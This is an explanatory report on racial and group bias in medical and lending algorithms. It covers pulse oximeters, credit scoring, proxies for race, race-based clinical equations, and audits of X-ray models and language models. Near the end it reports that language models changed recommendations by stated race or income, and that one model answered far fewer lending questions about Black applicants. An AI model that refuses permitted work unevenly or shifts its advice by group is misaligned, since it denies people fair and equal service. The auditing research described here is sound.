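Raising the target for Black patients could correct pulse oximeter readings that are too high by a fixed amount, but it cannot remove the greater variation in their readings. One early study found that a reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, while Black patients needed a reading of 95%. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, one accurate reading was a poorer guide to whether the next would be accurate in Black patients than in White patients.

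In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed better testing in its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The draft recommends that manufacturers test on at least 150 people, at least 25% of them with darker skin (MedPath, *FDA Issues Much Anticipated Guidance on Pulse Oximeters*). The trade press expected a final version that year (Van Alstin, *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*). The FDA still labels the document a draft and "not for implementation", although it includes pulse oximeters in its planned guidance for the 2026 fiscal year (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). Even a final version would not be binding, and years of existing readings would stay in the records that developers train models on.

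### Noise in thin credit files

Records can also be accurate but too sparse, as with incomplete family histories in medicine or short credit files in lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this problem in American mortgage lending. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people from 2009–2017 with data on property, lenders and income, and estimated ethnicity from names and addresses. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted whether mortgage applicants would fall seriously behind on their other loans in the next two years. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

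To find the cause, they ran the test for a shared model described earlier. They built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 details from each credit file. They then trained a separate model for each group and, in another version, gave the groups equal weight. Neither change affected the accuracy gap much. The separate models relied on similar details in similar ways, so a shared rule did not explain the gap for minority applicants.

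The credit score was less accurate for people with few accounts, with an AUC of 0.72 for those with one or two and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a serious past default, which makes future default harder to predict. These differences in credit files accounted for about half of the accuracy gap between groups. The rest was mostly among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because lower-paid and minority workers have less stable incomes. Adding records from payday lenders did not help.

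Noise affects approvals even when two groups are equally likely to repay. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines an applicant's score with what it knows about similar applicants:

estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average.

The weight *w* is close to 1 when the score is precise and close to 0 when it is noisy. Suppose the average is 60, the lender requires 70, and an applicant scores 80. With *w* = 0.8 the estimate is 76, and the lender approves. With *w* = 0.4 it is 68, and the lender refuses. Lenders therefore cannot distinguish good applicants with thin files from average ones. If the average were above the cut-off, the same noise would lead lenders to approve some weak applicants, but in this market they refused about two-thirds of minority applicants.

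Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. In their model, scoring minority applicants as precisely as others would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half of the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people whom they would have approved with full information. Blattner and Nelson write in their summary that equal precision could halve disparities for disadvantaged groups, but in their detailed results low-income applicants gain only 0.8 points. The estimates also depend on simplifying assumptions, including perfect competition between lenders and a bell-shaped distribution of risk.

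A better algorithm alone cannot close this gap, because the credit file lacks the necessary information. If two people each have one credit card and identical payments, any model that uses only their credit files must give them the same score. Information from outside the file can help. When Blattner and Nelson limited their simulated lender to the credit score, mistaken refusals rose most for minority and low-income applicants. The surest remedy is a longer record of borrowing, which a person can build only by getting a loan.

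### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. Leaving those applicants out of the training data does not solve it. Suppose 100 people have low credit scores. Loan officers approve the 20 who have savings, which are not recorded in the model's data, and 18 of them repay. Of the 80 they refuse, 40 would have repaid. A model trained only on the approved loans would predict a 90% repayment rate for people with low scores, when the true rate is 58%. If the lender then used the model to make decisions, it could approve all 100, and 42 would default.

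The same mechanism can distort comparisons between groups. If loan officers require savings only from applicants in group B, those they approve will repay more often than approved applicants in group A with the same score. Past discrimination then makes group B look safer than it is. An auditor should ask what share of each group has a known outcome, and who decided which outcomes the lender would see.

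The easiest fix is to estimate what refused applicants would have done, which lenders call reject inference. In one version, a developer trains a model on the approved applicants, uses it to predict outcomes for the refused ones, and then trains a second model on the combined data. This assumes that approved and refused people with the same recorded details repay equally often. In the example above they do not, so the second model would repeat the first one's mistake while appearing to be based on more data.

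Blattner and Nelson had better evidence, because they could see how refused mortgage applicants handled their credit cards and car loans. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. Among approved applicants, default on these other loans was a useful but imperfect guide to default on the mortgage. Someone may keep up with a small card balance and still struggle with a $200,000 mortgage. The method is also least useful for people with no other loans, whose credit files are the thinnest.

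The study also used a natural experiment. American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their record in poorer neighbourhoods. If a bank makes 10 extra loans then and sees 3 extra defaults, the default rate among the extra borrowers is about 30%. The actual rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so the study found no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. But this result covers only people close to the cut-off, so it cannot show what would happen to applicants far below it.

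The most direct fix is to approve some refused applicants at random. If a lender approves one in 20, each approved applicant can represent 20 refused applicants in the data. Blattner told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that some financial technology firms already lend to people with low scores to learn who repays.

Learning this way costs money. The lender from the first section earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $2,000 on a default. If the randomly approved applicants have a 60% chance of repaying, it loses an average of $500 on each, or $500,000 on 1,000 loans. If 100 of these borrowers belong to a small group, the lender will know that group's repayment rate only to within about 10 percentage points. It may also have to wait years for the results. By then, about 400 borrowers will have defaulted, leaving them with a debt they cannot pay and a worse credit file. Testing only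 applicants just below the cut-off is cheaper, but it doesn't show whether those further below would repay.

Hospitals can run similar experiments by testing a random sample of patients whom doctors would not normally test. A blood test does little harm, but a biopsy or a CT scan is harder to justify in someone who seems healthy. Without such a sample, counting untested patients as healthy is most dangerous for groups whose illnesses doctors already miss, as with underdiagnosis on chest X-rays.

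The oximeter studies have the same weakness. They include only patients who had an arterial blood test, which doctors usually order when they are already worried. A normal oximeter reading gives doctors less reason to order the test, so some patients whose low oxygen the device misses will never have it. No study based on existing hospital records can count these patients.

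## Deciding whether the system may use race, sex or age

After choosing a target and checking the data, a developer still has to decide whether the model may use a person's race, sex or age. Deleting the attribute often changes the model's output less than people expect, because other inputs contain much of the same information. In medicine, there is also a serious case for including the attribute, so that the model can account for differences between groups or between their records.

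### A lender deletes race

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers in a northern postcode and 1,000 in a southern one. Racial group A makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south, and everyone else belongs to group B. In both places, 10% of A and 20% of B defaulted. A model that has both race and postcode as inputs gives no weight to postcode, because it doesn't improve the prediction once race is known.

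The lender now removes race from the data and retrains the model. In the north, the default rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. In the south, it is 18%. The model therefore adds six percentage points of risk for living in the south, although where people live has no effect on default. If the lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 15%, it approves the whole north and refuses the whole south, so 80% of group A and 20% of group B are approved.

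Deleting race did narrow the gap in estimated risk. The average estimate is now 13.2% for A and 16.8% for B, a difference of 3.6 points instead of 10. But the model now overstates the risk of A's members in the south and understates the risk of B's members in the north. When the other inputs matter only because they indicate group membership, as they do here,

remaining gap = original gap × *R*²,

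where *R*² is the share of the variation in group membership that the other inputs explain. Postcode alone gives an *R*² of 0.36. If the lender adds more inputs, such as type of phone, until they identify each borrower's group with 95% certainty, *R*² rises to 0.81 and the gap returns to 8.1 points. Deletion therefore achieves least in models with many inputs. Deleting the postcode as well has a cost, because a real postcode also contains information of its own, for example about local unemployment.

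### Reading race from an X-ray

Developers cannot remove race from a medical scan by deleting a column. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The models also performed well on image collections outside the training data.

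The team found no obvious explanation for how the models predicted race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the diagnoses attached to the images reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the bone density information from chest X-rays left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Models could usually predict race from one ninth of an image, and some still could when images were filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible. Blurring lowered the AUC to 0.64–0.72, but it also removes detail that a diagnosis may depend on.

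The team trained these models to identify race. A model trained to detect pneumonia may not use the same information, and only a separate test can show whether it does and whether its errors differ by race as a result.

Race is harder to predict from some kinds of image. For heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age and sex but weaker predictions of race, which generalized poorly to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could also partly explain their results. Whether models detect race directly or infer it from other characteristics, leaving out the race field does not remove the information. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025)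 report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### What machine learning changes in mortgages

More powerful models are better at inferring a deleted attribute, so a lender that replaces traditional statistics with machine learning might in effect start using race. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on US mortgage data in *Predictably Unequal?*. They distinguish triangulation, in which a model infers an excluded characteristic from the remaining inputs, from more flexible modelling of how the permitted inputs relate to default.

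A more flexible model can hurt a group even without inferring anyone's race. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high debts, and their true default rates are 2%, 3% and 10% in every group. A traditional model that fits a straight line to these rates predicts 1%, 5% and 9%. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so its estimates are one percentage point higher for people with low or high debts and two points lower for people with medium debts. If all of group B's borrowers have either low or high debts, the flexible model raises the estimated risk for all of them.

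Researchers can separate the two effects by giving the traditional model race as an input. If its predictions barely improve, little of the flexible model's advantage can come from inferring race.

Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their simulated credit market, it widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups, mainly because the models were more flexible rather than because they inferred race. A lender that removed every proxy for race would therefore leave most of the widening in place. It would have to compare outcomes by group and then decide whether more accurate pricing justifies the larger gap.

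### Earnest and the college default rate

A proxy can do harm even in a very simple model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults at each college. Applicants gained or lost points because of the records of others who had attended their college, much as the southern borrowers did because of their neighbours.

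The office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. Its announcement refers to AI models, but the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, describes this model as a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose. The office also objected to a rule, in use until June 2023, that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. It alleged that the rule risked discrimination by national origin.

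Earnest denies the allegations and settled without a trial. The settlement document contains no figures for the size of the disparity, so it is better evidence of what a regulator will object to than of how much harm the variable caused. The settlement bars Earnest from using the college default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model, and requires annual fair-lending tests.

According to the office, Earnest also designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. Any lender that trains a model on past decisions risks reproducing the effect of a proxy that influenced them, even after deleting the proxy.

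### Race in kidney estimates

The opposite policy is to give the model the attribute openly. US law largely bars lenders from using race, so most of the debate is about medicine, where doctors have used race in formulas for decades. Age and sex are less controversial, and the kidney, lung and heart equations that have dropped race still use both.

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood by measuring its level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Poor filtration raises that level, but so does having more muscle. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, explains that an equation published in 1999 included a race coefficient because Black patients had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured filtration. Its 2009 successor kept a race coefficient. The usual justification was the unverified assumption that Black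 people have more muscle.

The race coefficient raised a Black patient's estimated kidney filtration rate by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025). For example, an estimate of 55 became 64. Doctors treat a rate below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could delay a diagnosis and, in more advanced disease, a place on the transplant list.

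In 2021 American kidney specialists recommended equations for estimating kidney function that do not include race. The new creatinine equation gives Black patients lower estimates than before and tends to give other patients slightly higher ones. As a result, Black patients near a threshold are treated earlier, and some other patients no longer meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Lower estimates also have drawbacks, because doctors use them to limit the doses of certain drugs.

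A better measurement can make the argument about race less important. LaShyra Nolen, a doctor who favours race-neutral medicine, points out in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* that muscle affects cystatin C, another substance in the blood, less than it affects creatinine. Measuring cystatin C can also improve kidney function estimates for older people, who often have less muscle than a creatinine equation assumes.

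Mensah's commentary discusses a test of the 2021 equation in HELIUS, a study of 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. Replacing the 2009 equation with it lowered the estimates of Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants by roughly 9 to 10 units. The share with an estimate below 60 rose from 1.4% to 2.9% among Ghanaian participants and from 1.3% to 2.3% among African Surinamese participants. It fell from 1.2% to 0.8% among participants of non-African descent.

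The two equations nevertheless agreed almost perfectly on who had chronic kidney disease, and the switch barely changed estimates of heart risk from SCORE2, a European score that can take kidney function into account. But most of the diagnoses depended on protein in the urine, which neither equation affects. The participants' average age was only 44, so few had an estimate near 60, where a change of 10 units matters most. The researchers also did not follow participants to see who became ill, so the study cannot show that the switch preserves accuracy, although Mensah suggests it offers early evidence of this.

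### Race-neutral lung tests

A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out. Software compares the result with those of healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and typically treats the lowest 5% as abnormal. Equations from 2012 also used separate ranges for different racial groups. In 2023, American and European lung societies endorsed a single set of equations, GLI Global, that averages across groups.

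Suppose the lower limit of normal for men of a certain age and height was 3.2 litres for White patients and 2.8 litres for Black patients, and the new limit is 3.0 litres for both. A Black man who blows out 2.9 litres moves from normal to abnormal, while a White man who blows out 3.1 litres moves from abnormal to normal.

Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, applied both sets of equations to past lung function tests at a Boston hospital. Switching from the race-specific to the race-neutral equations changed the result on at least one of two main measurements from normal to abnormal for 190 of 988 Black patients (19.2%), and from abnormal to normal for 3,348 of 22,297 White patients (15.0%).

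The new results could reveal missed disease or raise false alarms, so the team compared how fast patients' lung function declined. The volume that Black patients could blow out in one second fell by 2.06% a year among those whose results changed from normal to abnormal, compared with 1.59% among those who were normal under both equations and 1.89% among those who were abnormal under both. This pattern would be expected if the old equations had missed disease, but the differences were not statistically significant. The total volume blown out fell no faster in the reclassified Black patients than in those with normal results. The paper's summary still describes the reclassified patients' decline as accelerated, which overstates the evidence.

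Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, defend the use of race. In data from 9,147 patients in California, equations with race fitted healthy people's results better. They report that, among Black patients, the race-neutral equations missed 27% of those with airway obstruction, and 45% of the positive results from these equations were false. However, they used a race-specific equation to decide who had the condition, so they counted every disagreement with it as an error by the race-neutral equation.

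A lung-function equation fits the data better when it includes race, but that doesn't settle whether it should. Black people blow out 12–15% less air on average than White people of the same age, sex and height. If poor housing or polluted air causes part of that difference, an equation that includes race treats the damage as normal.

Whether an abnormal result helps a patient depends on the decision that follows. Horsfall and colleagues collected estimates of what the race-neutral equations would change.

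| Decision | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for lung impairment | Eligibility for payments doubles | Eligibility falls by 25% |
| Jobs that require a lung test, such as firefighting | More disqualifications | Fewer disqualifications |
| Waiting time for a lung transplant | 4.3 days shorter | 1.1 days longer |

Surgeons may also decide that a patient's lungs are too weak for an operation. In a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the switch reduced referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. A Black worker with damaged lungs could therefore gain compensation but lose access to surgery because of the same change.

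### Heart risk without race

The standard American equations from 2013 used separate formulas for African American and other patients to estimate their ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. In March 2026, new US guidelines replaced them with the PREVENT equations, which do not use race. PREVENT accounts for kidney health and can use a patient's zip code, according to Nolen's Undark article.

Better data could explain much of PREVENT's advantage over the 2013 equations. Nolen writes that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed, but PREVENT's developers changed much more than the race term. They used data on 6 million patients, while the 2013 equations relied on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. Horsfall and colleagues report that a 2018 revision of the older equations with more diverse data also improved predictions, especially for Black Americans.

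The zip code is the same kind of input as the postcode in the lending example. In a heart-risk model, it can be a useful sign of living conditions that affect health, but it may also restore some of the information about race that the developers removed.

### When a race term allows for poor records

Some of the best evidence for using race comes from cases where records are less informative for one group than for another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black, from a study in the southeastern United States. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of the cancer, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants were slightly more likely to develop it. Black participants were also less likely to know their family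 history.

With age held constant, White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of developing the cancer within ten years than those who did not. For Black participants, a reported family history made no detectable difference to the odds.

A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In the model Zink and colleagues fitted without race, a family history was associated with 26% higher odds. When they added race, the figure was 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. The new model also gave Black participants without a reported family history 38% higher odds than similar White participants. The model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk, and adding race raised their share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more Black patients access to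 screening.

Among Black participants, the AUC rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, so the model became barely better at predicting which of them would develop cancer. The change mainly raised their estimates as a group. Since fewer than 7% of all participants reported a family history, most of that rise must come from the 38% adjustment. Zink and colleagues attribute this difference to several likely causes, including unequal access to screening and care.

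Missing family histories alone are also unlikely to explain why the variable was uninformative for Black participants. Suppose a true family history raises risk by 74% in both groups, 10% of Black participants have one, and half of those go unreported. Of every 95 Black participants with no reported history, 5 would have one, which would raise the group's average risk by only about 4%. Participants with a reported history would still have about 67% higher risk than those without. The result held when the team coded family history in other ways, but false reports, differences in screening or chance may have contributed. The race term improves the predictions whatever the cause, and it might still be needed with better records.

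### Why better predictions may change little

A more accurate risk estimate helps a patient only if it leads to a different decision. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Those without race underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of both cancers. Yet including race left the recommendation unchanged for 98% of people for heart disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer.

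The people whose recommendations changed were mostly close to the threshold, where a wrong decision costs little. Let the benefit of treating someone who has or would develop the disease be 1, and let the cost of treating anyone be *t*. For a patient with risk *r*, the expected gain from treatment is then

*r* − *t*.

The gain is zero when *r* equals *t*, so *t* is also the right threshold. For heart disease, *t* is 7.5%. If a patient's true risk is 8.5% and a model without race estimates 7%, the patient misses a treatment with an expected gain of 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01.

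Across 10,000 people, using race added 2.0 units of benefit for heart disease to the 388 units provided by the model without race. It added 0.49 units to the 11 for breast cancer and 1.76 units to the 158 for lung cancer.

Using race matters more when treatment is scarce. Suppose a health system can treat only people whose heart risk exceeds 12%, roughly the riskiest quarter. If it wrongly leaves out someone with a true risk of 13%, that person loses 0.055 units, more than five times the loss in the previous example. In this scenario, Coots and colleagues found that using race added about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of about 533.

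They assumed that the models with race were accurate, and they made the other versions by averaging over race instead of training new models with better inputs. Both choices probably make race look more useful than it would be in practice. But they also assumed that every patient benefits equally from treatment, and race would matter more if some groups benefited more than others.

### The objection that race terms teach false biology

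Critics of race terms also object to the implication that bodies differ biologically by race. Horsfall and colleagues trace the adjustment of lung tests to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who reported that enslaved Black people had 20% lower lung function than free White people. He took this as proof that Black people were biologically suited to slavery. The mathematician Kelly Miller was among the Black scholars who challenged such reasoning, but later researchers continued to attribute the difference to biology. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference without properly accounting for social and environmental conditions, and lung-testing devices around the world came to include adjustments based on its finding.

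Adjusting for race can hide evidence that the adjustment is wrong. If software treats a low lung volume as normal for Black patients, doctors see no abnormal result to investigate. Researchers then have less reason to look for causes such as malnutrition or poor living conditions, and the low average continues to look innate.

Race is also a crude measure of biology. Racial categories group together people with very different ancestry and living conditions. Nolen describes doctors having to guess a patient's race to complete the old heart-risk calculation.

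Supporters of race-aware models can reply that a race term can stand for unequal care and exposure to racism, which also affect health, rather than for biology. This reply is more convincing for a model that predicts future cancer than for one that defines a healthy lung. The cancer model should reflect everything that raises a patient's risk, including unequal care, whereas a definition of healthy lungs should not treat the effects of unequal conditions as normal. The history shows how false beliefs entered medical formulas, but it is weaker evidence that the formulas still spread those beliefs among doctors.

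### Questions for the designer

A 2024 review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the effects of removing race depend on the clinical context. Horsfall and colleagues report that a panel of 14 experts and stakeholders also advised against removing it before examining how a particular model is used. A designer who is legally free to choose should ask six questions.

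1. How well do the other inputs predict the attribute? Train a separate model to guess it from them. If the guesses are good, deleting the attribute will not remove its influence.
2. What does the attribute stand for, and can the system measure that directly? Cystatin C reduces the need to guess at muscle mass. A lender can use an applicant's own repayment record instead of the default rate at their college.
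3. Is the target fair to each group? If a hospital spends less on equally ill Black patients, a cost model that knows race can predict their lower spending more accurately and rank them even lower for extra care.
4. Whose decisions would change? Run both versions on the same people, count those who cross the threshold in each group, and estimate what each change is worth to them.
5. Does being flagged help the person, and is the help scarce? A cancer model may offer screening to everyone above the threshold, while a transplant list has to put one patient ahead of another. A lung result can also cost someone a job.
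6. Can the system obtain the attribute reliably for everyone? Vyas and colleagues had to leave out Asian patients because the 2012 equations distinguish Northeast from Southeast Asian ancestry and the hospital's records do not.

Auditors may need the attribute even if the designer excludes it from the model, because they cannot calculate error rates for each group without recorded or estimated group membership.

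## Measuring a medical or lending system's results group by group

An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can compare how often the system is wrong in each group. With some systems, the auditor can change only the stated group in a case and see whether the output changes. A lender's auditor can compare how often approved borrowers in each group repay. These methods measure different things, so a system can pass one and fail another.

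### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a standard image model on X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda, first on each set separately and then on all 707,626 images together. The model can label an X-ray "no finding", meaning it shows none of the listed diseases. A sick patient who gets this label may wait longer for a doctor or go untreated, so the team compared how often sick patients in each group got it, using one cut-off for everyone.

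In the Boston data, the miss rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. The hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so these results may not hold for healthier patients.

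Women and younger patients also had the highest miss rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the Bethesda data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the figure for patients over 80 was based on only 37 images. The Bethesda hospital is also unusual because it admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

Groups with high miss rates generally had low false positive rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model was biased towards labelling members of these groups healthy, and was not simply noisier for them, since noise would have raised both rates.

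### Could disease rates or wrong labels explain the gap?

A model can flag a smaller share of one group just because that group has less disease. Suppose a model gives each of 100 older and 100 younger patients a score of 0.8 or 0.2. The scores are correct for both age groups, so 80% of patients who score 0.8 are sick, and 20% of those who score 0.2 are. The model flags everyone who scores 0.8, which is 50 of the older patients and 10 of the younger ones.

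| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 50 | 26 |
| Sick but not flagged | 10 | 18 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are sick | 20% | 20% |

Few of the younger patients look ill, so most of the disease among them is in people with low scores. The younger group's miss rate is more than three times the older group's, and its false positive rate is much lower, the same pattern as in the X-ray study. The last row is still the same for both groups. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated that row for their own model, women and younger patients did better than men and older patients. The team attributes this to differences in disease rates.

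Wrong labels can also create a gap. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and its accuracy in different groups was unknown. Suppose a model misses 20% of truly sick patients in every group. In group A, the software labelled 100 patients as sick and was always right. In group B, it also labelled 100 as sick, but 10 of them are healthy. If the model correctly classifies those 10 as healthy and misses 18 of the other 90, the measured miss rate will be 28% for B and 20% for A.

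Label errors can hide a gap too. If radiologists miss a disease more often in women and the model copies them, the audit will count their shared mistakes as correct answers. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider this likely, because earlier research found that doctors underdiagnose several of the same groups. They also argue that a lower disease rate in a group does not justify a higher miss rate, since a sick patient needs care either way. This argument concerns which gap matters most and doesn't show that a better reader of the same images could avoid the gap.

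Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared three radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of from disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays, CheXzero was at least as accurate as the radiologists at detecting three conditions, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did. Because the radiologists read the same images, and the correct answers came from other radiologists rather than software, disease rates and errors in software-extracted labels alone are unlikely to explain the model's larger gaps.

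The evidence is much weaker for the widest gap that Yang and colleagues highlight, between Black women and White men. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection show Black patients, and 41% show women. If the 666 test images have a similar mix, only about 15 show Black women, and fewer show Black women with a given disease. So few patients could not support the P-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ that Yang and colleagues report for this comparison. They probably got it by comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images as if each were new evidence.

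A larger test used 39,053 Spanish X-rays that doctors had labelled by hand. The miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest difference was 24 points, for multiple nodules. For breathing tubes in the neck, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 was 100 points, so the model caught every case in one group and none in the other. There were only 163 such images across all ages, so one of those groups may have been tiny.

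The gaps between groups also depend on where the test data come from. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model on images from the Boston hospital where it was trained, but generally larger ones on images from elsewhere. A hospital that buys a model therefore can't rely on an audit that the developer ran on its own data.

### Changing only the stated group

In a counterfactual audit, an auditor submits the same case to a language model several times, changing only the words that describe the patient. This tests whether the group itself affects the output, which comparing error rates does not show. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answer, because any consistent change in the output must come from the changed words.

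*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions, one without social or demographic details, and the models produced 1.7 million outputs. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias, calls this the largest multi-model study of bias in emergency care. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income.

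The results for mental health are similar in Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, a study of ten models and 100 digestive complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 50% higher for a Black transgender woman, 49% for a low-income patient and 63% for a homeless Black patient than for the version without social details. But another language model, ChatGPT-o1, wrote all 100 cases, so they may not resemble those that doctors see.

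Not every such difference is necessarily a mistake. A homeless patient may be less able to recover safely after going home, and poverty affects mental health. A scan can find a disease or lead to unnecessary tests. The method shows that the description changed the recommendation, but doctors still have to judge which recommendation was right.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested models on emergency triage, a task where race and sex should rarely matter, using a standard whose guidelines set the same rules for all demographic groups. They took 205 real cases, removed those with mostly missing data, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining case, one for each combination of six racial groups and two sexes. The models assigned each version a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

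The largest differences did not follow the usual pattern of disadvantage. GPT-4o mini treated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than White men, with average levels of 2.38 and 3.05 (lower is more urgent). Lee and colleagues write that White men had the lowest priority in every model, but their own results show this for only three of the seven, including one tie. They also describe bias in all the models, but after they corrected for repeated testing, only five showed a significant difference: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini did not. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men from 0.66 levels to 0.22.

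Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave 19 cases to versions of three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Changing a patient's sex, ethnicity, income, education or insurance also affected how highly these models ranked the main diagnosis in 11 of the cases. Insured patients had an advantage, but the other changes did not consistently favour any group. An average across cases would therefore show little bias, even though such a model is unreliable.

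Newer tests are more reassuring, at least for simple tasks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), published in November, found no measurable disparity in the open-weight models it audited, and cites a similar result for the most recent proprietary ones. The prompts were short and required answers in a fixed format. The same open-weight families still showed bias in other work, for example by responding to stigmatising language in triage notes. Finding no disparity on one task is therefore weak evidence about how a model will handle longer notes or free-text advice.

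A model that ignores race can pass a counterfactual audit and still work less well for Black patients. If an auditor changes "White" to "Black" in a record with an oximeter reading of 91%, the reading stays the same, and so does the model's answer. But oximeters tend to read too high on dark skin, so a real Black patient with that reading is probably sicker than a White patient with the same reading. Only comparing error rates by race would reveal that the model misses more sick Black patients.

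### Language models as mortgage underwriters

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran a counterfactual audit of lending. They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or White and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

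GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, about the same effect as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for riskier applications. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

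The team tested eight models available in April 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, two sizes of Llama 3, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval results varied more, partly because the Llama models approved nearly everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every question about White applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants, often responding that race should not be a factor. An auditor who discards refusals would miss this difference.

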